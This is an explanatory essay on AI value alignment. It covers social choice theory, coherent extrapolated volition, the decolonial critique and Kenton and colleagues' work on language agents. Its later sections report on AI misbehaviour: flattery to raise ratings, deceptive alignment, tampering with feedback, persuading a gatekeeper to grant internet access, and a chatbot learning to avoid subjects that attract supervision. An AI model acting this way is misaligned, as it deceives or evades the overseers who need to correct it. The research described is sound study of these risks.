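The remaining route is to accept that people want different things and try to combine their views fairly. Social choice theory is the study of how to do this. Gabriel distinguished two ways of applying it. In the aggregationist version, an AI system collects people's ethical preferences and combines them while it operates. In the democratic version, people discuss and vote on the principles that will govern the system.

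The aggregationist version has the same problems that preferences do. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Gabriel mentioned the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which several million people decided whom a self-driving car should hit. Almost everyone preferred fewer deaths. But as he recalled it, people in many parts of the world also thought the lives of the affluent mattered more than the lives of the poor, and a system that faithfully added up their answers would rank lives the same way. Designers could filter out such preferences or add a rule about equality, but they would then need a principle for deciding what to filter.

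Even decent preferences can be impossible to combine into a consistent group ranking, a difficulty the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose three residents of a town are choosing the main principle for a public AI assistant. Under Autonomy, it does what users want unless this harms others. Under Welfare, it does what is best for each user. Under Equality, it puts the worst-off users first.

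| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Autonomy | Welfare | Equality |
| Ben | Welfare | Equality | Autonomy |
| Chen | Equality | Autonomy | Welfare |

They decide to compare the principles two at a time and follow the majority. Amara and Chen prefer Autonomy to Welfare, Amara and Ben prefer Welfare to Equality, and Ben and Chen prefer Equality to Autonomy. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each resident's ranking is consistent.

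If the residents first vote between Autonomy and Welfare and then put the winner against Equality, Equality wins. If they start with Welfare and Equality, Autonomy wins, and if they start with Equality and Autonomy, Welfare wins. The principle held for the final vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result. An AI system that kept switching to whatever a majority preferred would never settle. Each switch would please two people out of three, but after three switches the system would be back where it started.

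In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the result: when two or more people rank three or more options, no method of combining their rankings satisfies five conditions that all seem reasonable. In plain words, these are:

- The method works for any rankings people might have.
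- It produces a complete and consistent ranking for the group, without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the outcome.

Majority voting fails the condition on consistency. Developers implicitly use the Borda count, a points system, when they pool raters' comparisons into a reward model. It fails the condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how raters rank those two. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. An answer gets one point each time a rater places it above another answer, so A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, and B wins. If we remove C, which nobody ranked first, A beats B by 3 points to 2. A developer could therefore change which of two answers comes out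 ahead by changing which other answers the raters see.

Arrow's theorem implies that any rule for combining rankings must violate at least one of his conditions. The political scientist William Riker drew a much stronger conclusion, that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is incoherent. Others reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, that nobody can reasonably demand all the conditions at once.

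The theorem also doesn't imply that cycles will occur in every group. Suppose the options differ only in how readily an assistant may overrule its user: never, in emergencies, or whenever it thinks best. If everyone has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it, their rankings are "single-peaked", and majority voting produces a consistent result. The residents' rankings aren't single-peaked, because whichever principle goes in the middle of the line, somebody ranks it last. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no ordering of the options makes Condorcet's example single-peaked. Real disputes over AI could be of either kind, but arguments about several values at once are more likely to produce cycles.

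Finally, Arrow's result applies to methods that use only rankings. Chen may care intensely about equality while Amara hardly minds which principle wins, but the table doesn't show this. The economist Amartya Sen took the theorem to mean that rankings alone contain too little information for good collective decisions. A rule that can compare how much is at stake for each person has more options, though those comparisons also require moral judgments.

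Gabriel used such impossibility results to argue against the aggregationists and preferred democratic methods, but he admitted that the results apply to voting as well. He also saw the threat of a regress, since a vote on how to vote needs a voting rule too. Because Arrow's theorem applies to both approaches, it gives no reason to prefer democracy to aggregation.

Gabriel had other reasons for preferring it. Groups that vote may make better decisions, majority rule lets more people live under rules they have supported, and giving each person one vote treats people as equals. Above all, voting can make a decision legitimate. A philosopher can show that a principle is justified, but people who have endorsed it have a further obligation to follow it. Discussion also helps, because Arrow's theorem takes everyone's ranking as fixed, whereas people who talk to each other can change their rankings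 or come up with a new option.

People couldn't vote on everything an AI system does, so Gabriel drew on a proposal by Mahendra Prasad to divide decisions into tiers. People might delegate the rules for minor objectives, while the "constitution" that sets the system's basic goals and conduct would need much stronger public support. He didn't say which voting rule to use or whether individuals or states should vote.

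### Objections from the forums

The alignment community's response was friendly and fairly brief. Rohin Shah summarised the paper in February 2020 in issue 85 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, under the title *The normative questions we should be asking for AI*. Shah was excited to see big-picture alignment work from DeepMind but thought the technical problem was more urgent than the normative one, a position Shah acknowledged was controversial.

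Gabriel offered several approaches, called them tentative, and was most sceptical about the one that relies on a formula for adding up preferences. The forum user who shared the paper in January therefore misread him in worrying that the paper fixed a method of aggregation too early. The worry makes more sense as a warning about any procedure that people can't later revise.

Commenting on a longer review of the paper, the same user called the question of combining values premature. Another commenter wondered whether "pie-dividing" problems, such as how to weigh equality against total welfare, would need a separate solution, or whether the process that taught an AI system to behave well might also solve them. Later developments have counted against this view. Developers began pooling the judgments of many raters, and so weighing people against one another, long before anyone had worked out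 how to specify human values. The learning process wasn't neutral either, because it implicitly combined those judgments by Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their rank.

The review itself, MichaelA's *[Article review] Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, contained the most detailed criticism. MichaelA agreed with much of the paper but thought its case against searching for a true morality was too quick and too confident. He argued that the flaws of existing theories don't show that nobody will ever find a better one, and that a true theory might have counterintuitive implications, so having them doesn't prove a theory wrong. MichaelA thought people might find a true theory through a "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would think hard about its values before taking any large, irreversible action.

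MichaelA was right about this, but the point does little damage to Gabriel's argument, the rest of which supposes that someone has found the true morality. The argument depends far more on whether the discoverer could persuade everyone else. MichaelA saw no reason to infer from today's disagreements that people would still disagree in a world that had discovered the true morality. That world would probably have very advanced AI or much more intelligent people, and doubters could perhaps go through the evidence and arguments that had led to the theory. If some people still rejected it, they might do so out of ignorance or bad reasoning, and then it might be wise not to give their disagreement full weight.

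In the comments, someone asked how anybody could know that a theory was impossible to communicate without having the theory. MichaelA defended Gabriel with an analogy: we can be fairly sure that someone who proved a famous mathematical conjecture couldn't explain the proof to a random stranger, even if we know nothing about the proof yet. But MichaelA objected to Gabriel's certainty. The objection was fair, because Gabriel first says there is "no way" to communicate the truth reliably, then a few lines later says only that persuasion is "unlikely".

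### Gabriel's answers

Gabriel didn't reply to the review directly, but Lucas Perry raised several of the same points when he interviewed him for the Future of Life Institute. Gabriel first asked how anyone would know that they had found the true theory, since many people in history had been sure they had and gone on to do terrible things. He said that even if philosophers reached an answer after a thousand-year conference, they would still meet people who reasonably disagreed, and acting on the answer would still be a leap of faith. He saw great value in a worldwide conversation about values, but he didn't see why it should wait for a long reflection, and he doubted that anyone could pause technology for one.

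He also considered the reverse case, in which somebody alive today already has the true moral theory and we refuse to accept it. Most people would want that person to argue with them, not build a powerful machine that enforces the theory. This is a good answer to the suggestion that we may discount mistaken dissenters, because nobody can tell from the inside that they are one.

Gabriel's best reply concerns what he called the "master argument", one so good that it would convince anyone. He doubted that one exists, since real-world moral progress has taken much more than giving reasons. But if he was wrong, whoever had the argument could present it through the political process and win. Planning for disagreement therefore does little harm if people turn out to converge, whereas planning for convergence could end in domination if they don't. That is enough to defend his conclusion against MichaelA's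 objection, even with "unlikely" in place of "no way". It does assume that the principles stay open to change, because a master argument is no use if society has already locked in the wrong ones. Gabriel accepted this and wanted small steps, perhaps for ever, each subject to negotiation and democratic control.

Perry then raised a harder case, a mind so superior that it really does know what would be best for everyone. Perry suspected that we object to domination mainly because people are poor judges of each other's welfare, so the objection should weaken as the judge improves. Gabriel thought that freedom to make one's own decisions mattered for its own sake, and that even a perfect paternalist would need people's consent. Neither convinced the other, as Gabriel's theory would predict.

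The objection that fair principles themselves rest on a moral claim does hold. It came up when Perry asked about religious fundamentalists who reject the whole project. Gabriel conceded that no procedure could satisfy everyone and that society might have to impose its principles on people who won't compromise. To explain why it is acceptable to impose values on them and not on others, he said that pluralism rests on a claim about value: people are entitled not to be dominated so long as they are prepared not to dominate others. He called this a deep moral claim that one might simply have to assert. A commenter on MichaelA's review had similarly suspected that looking for "fair" principles might be the search for morality under another name.

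So Gabriel's approach isn't neutral between moral views. It replaces a complete moral theory with a much smaller one, about equality and domination, which more people can accept. For those who don't accept it, he also argued on prudential grounds that groups that fight over their values all tend to lose. That argument works best among groups of similar strength. A group with a decisive advantage, such as much more powerful AI than anyone else has, would have less reason to bargain.

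### Coherent extrapolated volition

The forums already had a well-known proposal for dealing with disagreement. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that an AI system should act on the wishes humanity would have if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The system would predict these wishes, repeat the exercise for humanity as a whole, and keep the wishes that converge. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure from which the system would derive its actual goals.

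Yudkowsky's proposal resembles an overlapping consensus in that both depend on agreement among people who differ. But his agreement is between hypothetical people, and nobody alive has to approve of the result. Suppose the system predicts that after enough reflection everyone would give up eating meat. That prediction could guide the system now under Yudkowsky's proposal, whereas Gabriel's would first require persuading actual people. If they refused, animals would go on suffering because of what may be a moral mistake.

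Idealisation can correct errors that almost everyone shares, which Gabriel also wanted a good process to do, but it gives enormous power to whoever designs the idealisation. Relying on what people actually endorse protects them from that power but may preserve their prejudices. Gabriel hoped that public argument would slowly improve what people are willing to endorse. This has happened before, though the people who had to wait for it usually suffered greatly.

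In a footnote, Gabriel observed that Yudkowsky's proposal may also need social choice theory. Somebody has to decide whose wishes to extrapolate, how far, and how much agreement is enough. The wishes also might not converge, which LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the proposal's main problems. The same page says Yudkowsky considered his essay on the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because it had confused a procedure for getting started with a description of a good world to live in.

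### Doing without convergence

Five years after Gabriel's paper, a group of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, argued that people working on alignment should stop expecting moral convergence at all. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, gave the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" to the idea that rational people with enough time and information, and free of bias and coercion, would end up with the same ethics. They compared it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Yudkowsky's proposal was their main example of a theory that depends on the axiom. (A disclaimer states that the opinions are the researchers' own and not those of Google DeepMind.)

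Leibo and colleagues point to deep disagreements that persist despite education, information and time to think. This doesn't refute the axiom, because nobody has observed people under ideal conditions, and MichaelA could make the same reply to them as to Gabriel. They mostly make a more cautious claim, that convergence is something to study and that nobody should build safety plans on it.

Leibo and colleagues also disagree with Gabriel, who still hoped that people could agree on principles for AI while disagreeing about the rest of morality. They doubt that societies need even this much agreement. In their view, courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise hold societies together, and people can obey a rule they dislike. A litigant accepts an unfavourable ruling because the process seems valid. Others comply out of self-interest or inertia, or because the state forces them to,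 as when the US federal government enforced school desegregation. Leibo and colleagues also distrust supposedly universal principles, which they think always carry assumptions from a particular culture. That would count against human rights as a neutral foundation for AI.

They would replace the question of how to align AI with human values with "How can we live together?", and they answer it with four proposals. First, AI systems should know much more about the setting where they work. A crude joke may be fine from an assistant that helps comedians write and unacceptable from one that provides technical support, even if the same model runs both, and a single system that has to suit every setting will end up bland everywhere. Second, communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. Third, systems should keep learning from approval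 and disapproval as norms change. Fourth, authority over these systems should be spread among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

This is a sensible account of manners, and it explains a familiar fault of chatbots. It is less convincing as a theory of how to settle serious moral conflict, because a society can be stable and unjust. A caste system may last for centuries, with everyone knowing what behaviour is appropriate. Leibo and colleagues deny that they are relativists. They say that they want to stop conflict from spiralling out of control, and that societies can justify rules against extreme acts such as war crimes on practical grounds. But peaceful coexistence is a value too, and a group strong enough to dominate its neighbours may not share it. Gabriel faced the same difficulty with fundamentalists and admitted that he needed a moral claim to deal with it.

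They also say little about what would happen if an AI system could manipulate the feedback meant to correct it. They call for decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when attacked, but don't explain how to build them.

Their practical proposal allows that a single general model could serve as the base for many local versions, with its provider maintaining "fundamental safety guardrails" for all of them. Those guardrails would apply to every community, including the ones that object, so the provider would still need a fair way to choose them.

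## The decolonial critique of value alignment (July 2020 onward)

Whoever writes the AI guardrails for every community has power over all of them. Six months after Gabriel's first draft, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) argued in *Decolonial AI* that power over AI often follows patterns established by colonial rule. Mohamed and Isaac were at DeepMind, and Png was at Oxford. Their paper ranked 87th on the analytics firm Altmetric's list of the most discussed research of 2020, according to an article also titled *Decolonial AI* (2021) on the knowledge-management website RealKM.

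### What outlasts colonial rule

Colonial powers took land, exploited labour and nature, and controlled social institutions directly. "Coloniality" means the patterns of power that remain after colonial rule ends. The sociologist Aníbal Quijano found them in authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. For example, a country may still teach its children in the coloniser's language sixty years after independence, because good jobs and most published research require it.

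Mohamed and colleagues applied this idea to algorithms. They borrowed the terms "metropole", for a centre of power, and "periphery", for the places it influences. They suggested that technology companies are today's metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. Two of the three authors worked for a technology company, and the paper includes a disclaimer that the views are their own. Mohamed and colleagues then described three forms of harm.

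Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated systems extend one group's unjust power over another. For example, a widely used American algorithm chose patients for extra medical care by using past spending on them as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected Black patients less often. Alignment researchers would recognise the mistake, because spending was a proxy for need just as points were a proxy for winning in CoastRunners. Mohamed and colleagues also asked why the proxy had seemed acceptable. Health systems were putting value for money ahead of correcting inequities when they chose software, and a better proxy would repair the algorithm without changing those priorities.

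Algorithmic exploitation occurs when the industry around AI takes unfair advantage of people. Much of AI depends on workers who label data for very low pay, often in countries with weak labour laws and sometimes in prisons. Mohamed and colleagues called this a complicated case because the work also brings income and flexible hours.

Their other example is testing systems on populations abroad, which is known as "ethics dumping" when the practices would be illegal or unacceptable at home. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because those countries had weaker data protection laws than Britain. Mohamed and colleagues described the firm as planning to use the tools later in American and British elections. That fits Nigeria better than Kenya, whose vote came after the firm's best-known work, on the 2016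 American election.

Algorithmic dispossession occurs when rules concentrate power and assets in the hands of a few. At the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows because it didn't reflect their priorities. Poorer countries may also end up copying guidelines that richer ones wrote for themselves. Development projects can have a similar effect when they bring AI to a poor community as a ready-made solution and give the community no control over it.

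### How far the colonial analogy stretches

This is a lot for one concept to cover. The paper's cases also include a predictive policing system in New Delhi and one that the data company Palantir tested in New Orleans without public approval. A government that watches its own citizens and a multinational that underpays its contractors may both be doing wrong, but stopping them would take different laws.

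The colonial analogy adds something only if colonial history explains what poverty, racism and weak regulation don't. Mohamed and colleagues pointed out that many data labellers live in former colonies and cited economic research that links present inequality to colonial activity. That history helps explain why wages there are low, but it explains less about the companies, which would presumably look for cheap labour and lax rules anywhere. The analogy works better for rule-making, since many countries missing from discussions of AI ethics also had little say in earlier international arrangements.

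The division into centre and periphery also hides differences on each side. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warned against reducing the world to "West and the rest", and *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) supports that warning. It compared how four models of Western origin responded to Turkish and found that their answers shifted in inconsistent directions. Llama-4 showed a large effect and GPT-4o showed none, although both are primarily English-language models. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats Turkish speakers therefore has to test that model, because knowing that its developer is Western isn't enough to predict the result.

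### Whose values count as human values

*Decolonial AI* discusses value alignment directly in only one paragraph. It describes the gap between what people want a system to do and what the system does, and cites Gabriel on the moral theories that might fill the gap. It then asks whose values and goals the system represents, and "who is empowered to articulate and embed these values". It adds that researchers should discuss social safety alongside technical safety.

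The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 mention human values, but Mohamed and colleagues criticised them for concentrating on autonomous weapons and the safety of very advanced AI without recognising that conflict zones in developing countries face such dangers first. They also argued that supposedly universal ethics often generalises from the ethics of whoever is dominant. On AI policy, they quoted Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut's advice to pay attention to "who sits at the table" and which concerns get sidelined.

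Suppose a company asks raters in one country to judge a chatbot's answers for harmlessness and calls the result alignment with human values. Recruiting raters from fifty countries would make that description more accurate, but the company would still write the question, choose the answers to compare and decide what to do when raters disagree. Mohamed and colleagues' point about power applies to those decisions as much as to the choice of raters.

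Gabriel accepted some of this critique. His January 2020 draft warned that encoding a single true morality could lead to domination. For this warning, he cited only Paola Ricaurte, who had studied how control of data reproduces colonial power. The published version also cites Mohamed and colleagues there and in a footnote on Ubuntu, a tradition in sub-Saharan philosophy that holds that "a person is a person through other persons". It also includes an ethic of mutual recognition and collective bonds among the candidates for AI to follow.

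Gabriel's search for fair principles answers part of the critique. It rules out imposing doctrines on people who reject them, as colonial governments did, and he looks for support in several of the world's moral traditions. But he starts from the idea that people are free and equal and asks what they could agree on, while Mohamed and colleagues were writing about people who meet as unequals.

If an AI company gave every country one vote on principles for its assistant, the votes would be equal, but the company's staff would still draft the options in English and interpret whichever one won. Some of the voters would also depend on the company's software and couldn't easily walk away. A hypothetical agreement among imaginary people avoids this pressure, but somebody has to work out what they would choose, and that person will probably work at a university or company in a rich country.

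However, the critique also relies on a moral premise, one very close to Gabriel's claim that people have a right not to be dominated. If nobody were entitled to equal standing, the critique would only be an observation that powerful countries write the rules. It therefore doesn't refute the idea of fair principles, but it does show that Gabriel's procedures presuppose a degree of equality they can't create.

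Mohamed and colleagues didn't take the claim that universal ethics is often the ethics of the powerful to imply relativism, in the sense that no culture may judge another. They ended by hoping for "beneficence and justice for all". But they drew on several views of decolonisation that are in tension. One rejects imitation of the West altogether, while another keeps existing knowledge and adds neglected traditions to it. They also wanted science to put marginalised people first.

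Deferring to local values can conflict with putting marginalised people first, for example when village elders want an assistant to refuse young women advice on contraception. Putting the women first seems right, but it relies on a standard that holds whether or not the elders accept it, such as human rights. Mohamed and colleagues listed "speaking for the oppressed" among the pitfalls of decolonial theory, but gave no method for deciding who may speak for a divided community.

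### From tactics to participation

One of the three tactics Mohamed and colleagues proposed was "critical technical practice", the AI researcher Philip Agre's term for building systems while questioning the assumptions behind them. A fairness researcher, for example, would ask whom a definition of fairness protects before trying to satisfy it.

Another tactic is reciprocal engagement, or "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre learn from those at the periphery. The paper's example is a system for scoring toxic comments. The people it affected exposed its limitations, and its developers documented improvements in later releases.

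The remaining tactic is to renew political communities, so that people can contest a system or have it withdrawn. Mohamed and colleagues wanted developers to replace benevolence with solidarity, and they named existing groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba.

An engineer may reasonably find the critique hard to use. Someone training a reward model would learn to ask who the raters are, document their views, and give other people a way to object, but wouldn't learn what to do when two groups object to opposite things. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledged that tactics don't lead to a conclusive method, which is reasonable for a paper about foresight but leaves the difficulties of social choice unresolved.

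Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, tried to supply more guidance in *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023). He found that earlier decolonial work had hardly engaged with alignment. He argued that colonisers changed the beliefs of the people they ruled, and that current alignment methods repeat this by treating one morality as absolute. He proposed opening up the models, opening the alignment process to society, and admitting excluded forms of knowledge, and he sketched a software architecture for doing so. He drew on *viśeṣa-dharma*, a Hindu concept of right and wrong that depends on context.

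This is more specific than anything in the 2020 paper, but it makes the worry about relativism more pressing. Particular duties in Hindu tradition have included caste duties, so a community that can build its own ethics into an open model may build in its hierarchy too.

The most practical continuation of the critique is participatory AI, which involves the people a system affects in making it. *Decolonial AI* had already recommended that developers design systems with communities. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, including Mohamed and Gabriel, reviewed the history of participation and examined three cases. They regarded participation as essential for understanding what historically marginalised communities need, but worried that it was becoming fashionable and wanted anyone who used the term to consider who mainly benefits.

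The word "participation" can cover very different arrangements. A company might pay speakers of a minority language to record sentences, then sell them a voice assistant. Or the speakers might own the recordings, decide who may use them and share in any profits. Both projects might produce equally accurate software, but only in the second could the speakers stop the project if they disliked where it was going.

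Wider participation does not make a system safe either, because an assistant could fail to follow even excellent principles written by a community. In the talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) observed that papers on bringing many perspectives into alignment showed little concern with safety. Mohamed and colleagues had found roughly the reverse in 2020, that technical safety research paid too little attention to society.

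### Pluralism inside the alignment community

Around the turn of 2021, alignment researchers were having a related argument among themselves, though it was more about philosophy than colonial history. Some complained that the field drew on too narrow a range of philosophy. It tended to model people as seekers of reward, equate rationality with maximising expected value, and judge acts by their outcomes. Researchers had inherited some of these habits from economics and computer science, and others from the recent success of deep learning. The worry was that if they kept to familiar approaches, they might miss ideas they needed.

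Confucian ethics offers one such idea. Game theorists usually explain social norms as tools that help people with existing preferences to coordinate. On one reading of Confucian thought, norms come before preferences. Bowing is only a convention, but without some such convention nobody could express reverence, or perhaps even fully feel it. A system that learned each person's preferences separately and then balanced them would therefore have the order wrong. It would need to learn how people acquire norms through teaching, ritual and criticism.

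Buddhist philosophy may bear on the more technical problem of what an agent should do when its picture of the world changes and no longer includes the things its goal refers to. The Madhyamaka school holds that no way of dividing up the world is uniquely correct, though some ways relieve suffering better than others. An agent might then choose its new concepts by the purposes they serve.

Sceptics reasonably replied that a Buddhist text can be illuminating to a person but far too imprecise to specify how a machine should revise its goals, and that the same is true of most Western philosophy. They also objected that an agent allowed to choose its own concepts might redefine "harm" to excuse what it was about to do.

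Another argument was that a field with a million researchers should explore many traditions, but one with five should probably concentrate on the kind of AI that people are building. This was more persuasive when the field was tiny than it is now, and it applies mainly to technical problems. When a choice is about whose way of life an AI system will favour, consulting people from other traditions is part of choosing fairly, whether or not it produces a better algorithm.

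The idea that norms come before preferences has since gained ground. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues relied on something like it when they proposed aligning assistants with the norms of a social role. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, call for "thick" models of value and for aligning institutions along with AI. A thick description of a value includes the social setting that gives it meaning, whereas a thin one might record only that a person prefers A to B.

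### A count of the literature in 2026

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, by Andrew Smart, Shazeda Ahmed, Abeba Birhane and three others, provides some data on whether the decolonial critique has changed ordinary alignment research. It doesn't cite *Decolonial AI*, but it addresses much the same question about whose values researchers have in mind. Smart and colleagues began with four very influential papers, collected 576 others from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 that seriously addressed value alignment. Two people read each paper and answered a set of questions about it.

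| What the paper does | Share of the 94 papers | How often two readers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Names no particular group whose values AI should follow | 91% | 80% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Uses preferences in place of values | 82% | 86% |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% |
| Describes values thinly | 66% | 53% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

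The last two results are weak, because the readers agreed only about half the time. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but their figures for the separate questions average about 70%. The sample is also skewed towards one branch of alignment, because all four starting papers concern training from human feedback or the assistants it produces. It isn't surprising, then, that most of the papers citing them use preferences and maximise something. The results describe that branch better than the whole field.

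But that branch produced the methods behind commercial chatbots, so the first row of the table is important. Only 29 of the 94 papers said how many people had rated the outputs, and the number was usually below 100. One of the four starting papers, on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, stated unusually plainly that the procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. *Culture in the Code* (2026) similarly concludes that "human" values are often Western ones in practice.

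Smart and colleagues also noticed a move towards what they call "alignment without humans". Because human raters are slow and expensive, some researchers now use language models to judge other models' answers, or to simulate the people whose preferences they want. This could spare low-paid workers some tedious or distressing labelling, but it also removes people who might have objected. A rater in Nairobi who thinks a question makes no sense where she lives can complain or leave it blank, whereas a model that imitates her will probably answer it.

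## Language agents and the ways designers can misspecify them (March 2021)

Even after a company decides whose values its chatbot should follow, it can mistakenly train a chatbot that doesn't follow them. Kenton and colleagues described how this might happen in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They defined a language agent as a machine-learning system whose only actions are text outputs in natural language. Their main example was GPT-3, but the definition also covered reinforcement learning agents that play text-based games. They contrasted language agents with the earlier surveys' delegate agent, which most writers had pictured with a physical body.

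The closest earlier work was the 2012 paper on question-answering "Oracle AI" by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They imagined an oracle that sits on one physical machine, has read-only access to background information, and can be reset by its operators. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Kenton and colleagues called this paper foundational for their own but dropped its assumption of human-level intelligence, which let them discuss systems already in use. They also focused less on how to contain a dangerous system and more on how designers might build one by accident.

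### Why start with text

Besides rapid progress and quick deployment, Kenton and colleagues had other reasons for starting with text. An agent limited to text has fewer ways to take control of its surroundings, so it should be easier to keep in check than a robot. A language agent might also be able to explain itself in words, which people understand more easily than a machine's movements. They added that developers still have to give the agent an incentive to explain itself truthfully.

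Kenton and colleagues thought text-only systems could also cause harm. When a group of doctors tried out GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients, it responded to a question about suicide with encouragement to go ahead. Language models also produced offensive and discriminatory text without being prompted to. Some of the bias was statistical and couldn't be detected from a single output, such as writing about doctors as men more often than as women. A much more capable agent might even persuade a human gatekeeper to give it internet access or control of machinery. Kenton and colleagues admitted that the line between language agents and delegate agents was fuzzy, since anyone could connect a model's text output to a machine.

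### Behaviour, intent, incentives and inner alignment

Kenton and colleagues started from the 2018 reward modelling agenda's question of how to get an agent to behave as its user intends. They called this the behaviour alignment problem. An agent may exploit loopholes in an imperfect objective, and even with a correct one it may do harmful things while pursuing it, such as tampering with the feedback it receives. Both problems may get worse as agents become more capable, because people have less time to step in.

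Contributors to the Alignment Forum had proposed two ways of dividing this problem. The intent-competence approach is to solve intent alignment first and then make the agent good at what it is trying to do. The define-optimize approach is to specify an objective that captures what the person wants and then train the agent to pursue it.

Rohin Shah compared intent-competence with define-optimize in a comment on Christiano's 2018 post about intent alignment. Shah preferred intent-competence because he expected a small error in an objective to do far more damage than a small lack of competence in a well-motivated agent. People also seem able to sincerely try to help each other, even though nobody can write down exactly what another person wants. The drawback of intent-competence is that "trying" is an informal idea, whereas define-optimize can use the mathematics of expected utility.

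Kenton and colleagues took this drawback seriously. Nobody knew how to define mathematically what it means for a system to try to do something, and asking the system would help only if there were a reason to trust its answer. A designer could combine the approaches by learning an objective that means "try to assist the human" and training the agent on it. But if the learned objective is slightly wrong, the agent will do whatever that objective rewards, which may not be assistance.

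Incentive alignment concerns the things an agent can influence to help achieve its main objective. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, had studied these incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent can gain by influencing something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its objective. For a chatbot trained on users' ratings, one such path runs from its answer through the user's mood to the rating, so flattery can raise the rating. The analysis applies if treating the chatbot as an optimiser helps predict its behaviour, so no one has to decide what the chatbot really intends.

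Inner alignment concerns how an agent behaves in situations it did not encounter in training. Training may produce a model that is itself an optimiser, with an objective that matches the designers' only in situations like those in training. Suppose a tutoring system is trained with pupils who say thank you only when they have understood. A model whose objective is to be thanked and one whose objective is for pupils to understand will behave identically until a pupil says thank you without having understood. In the most worrying case, deceptive alignment, a model with a different objective acts as if it shared the designers' objective because doing so serves its own.

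### Errors in the training data

Kenton and colleagues used "misspecification" to mean a gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented. They counted almost everything a designer supplies as part of the specification, including the training data, the reward and the learning algorithm.

In reinforcement learning, the reward function might contain a bug or leave out something the designer didn't think of. The agent's observations can also mislead it. For example, an agent that practises on simulated people may learn to suit quirks that real people don't have. This is a much more practical concern now than it was in 2021, because some researchers use language models to stand in for human raters.

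Language models learn mostly from text that their designers neither wrote nor checked. OpenAI tried to improve GPT-3's web data with an automatic filter that estimated how closely each page resembled a curated collection called WebText. But WebText had its own biases, so the model could still learn things its designers didn't want from pages that passed the filter.

Kenton and colleagues also predicted that text generated by language models would soon enter the training data of later ones, making models more confident in their own output. Whether models become more confident depends on how the text is generated. Suppose 60% of the web pages that mention a battle give the same wrong date. A model that repeats the dates in the same proportions leaves the error rate unchanged on average. But a model that always gives the most common date will be wrong every time. If its answers make up a quarter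 of the next training set, and the rest resembles the old one, the wrong date's share rises to 0.75 × 60% + 25% = 70%. After another round it reaches 77.5%.

Later experiments partly supported the prediction. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained over several generations on their predecessors' output lose the rarer parts of the original data. Other researchers found that keeping the original data in the training set largely prevents this loss.

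Developers and researchers now also deliberately train models on synthetic text. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues used synthetic documents to give models false beliefs in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops in code. The models' behaviour changed accordingly, so unwanted documents in a training set could plausibly change how a model behaves as well as make it overconfident.

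### Errors in the training process

A designer can have good data and a good reward and still choose the wrong algorithm. Kenton and colleagues took their example from a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people sometimes interrupt. It compares two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, with reward r and a new situation s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

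Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, b), taken over every available action b

SARSA: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next

Here γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning updates as if the agent will take the best available action next, while SARSA uses the next action actually taken, including any action a person forced on the agent.

Suppose a support chatbot can either bring up refunds, which leads to a resolution worth 10 points, or send a help page worth 8. When it brings up refunds, a supervisor interrupts half the time and ends the chat, and the chatbot gets 0 points. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning assigns bringing up refunds a value of 10, so the chatbot keeps doing it. SARSA assigns it a value of 5, the average of 10 and 0, so the chatbot sends the help page instead. It has learned to avoid subjects that attract supervision, although nobody changed the reward.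 A designer who wanted the chatbot to disregard interruptions should have used Q-learning.

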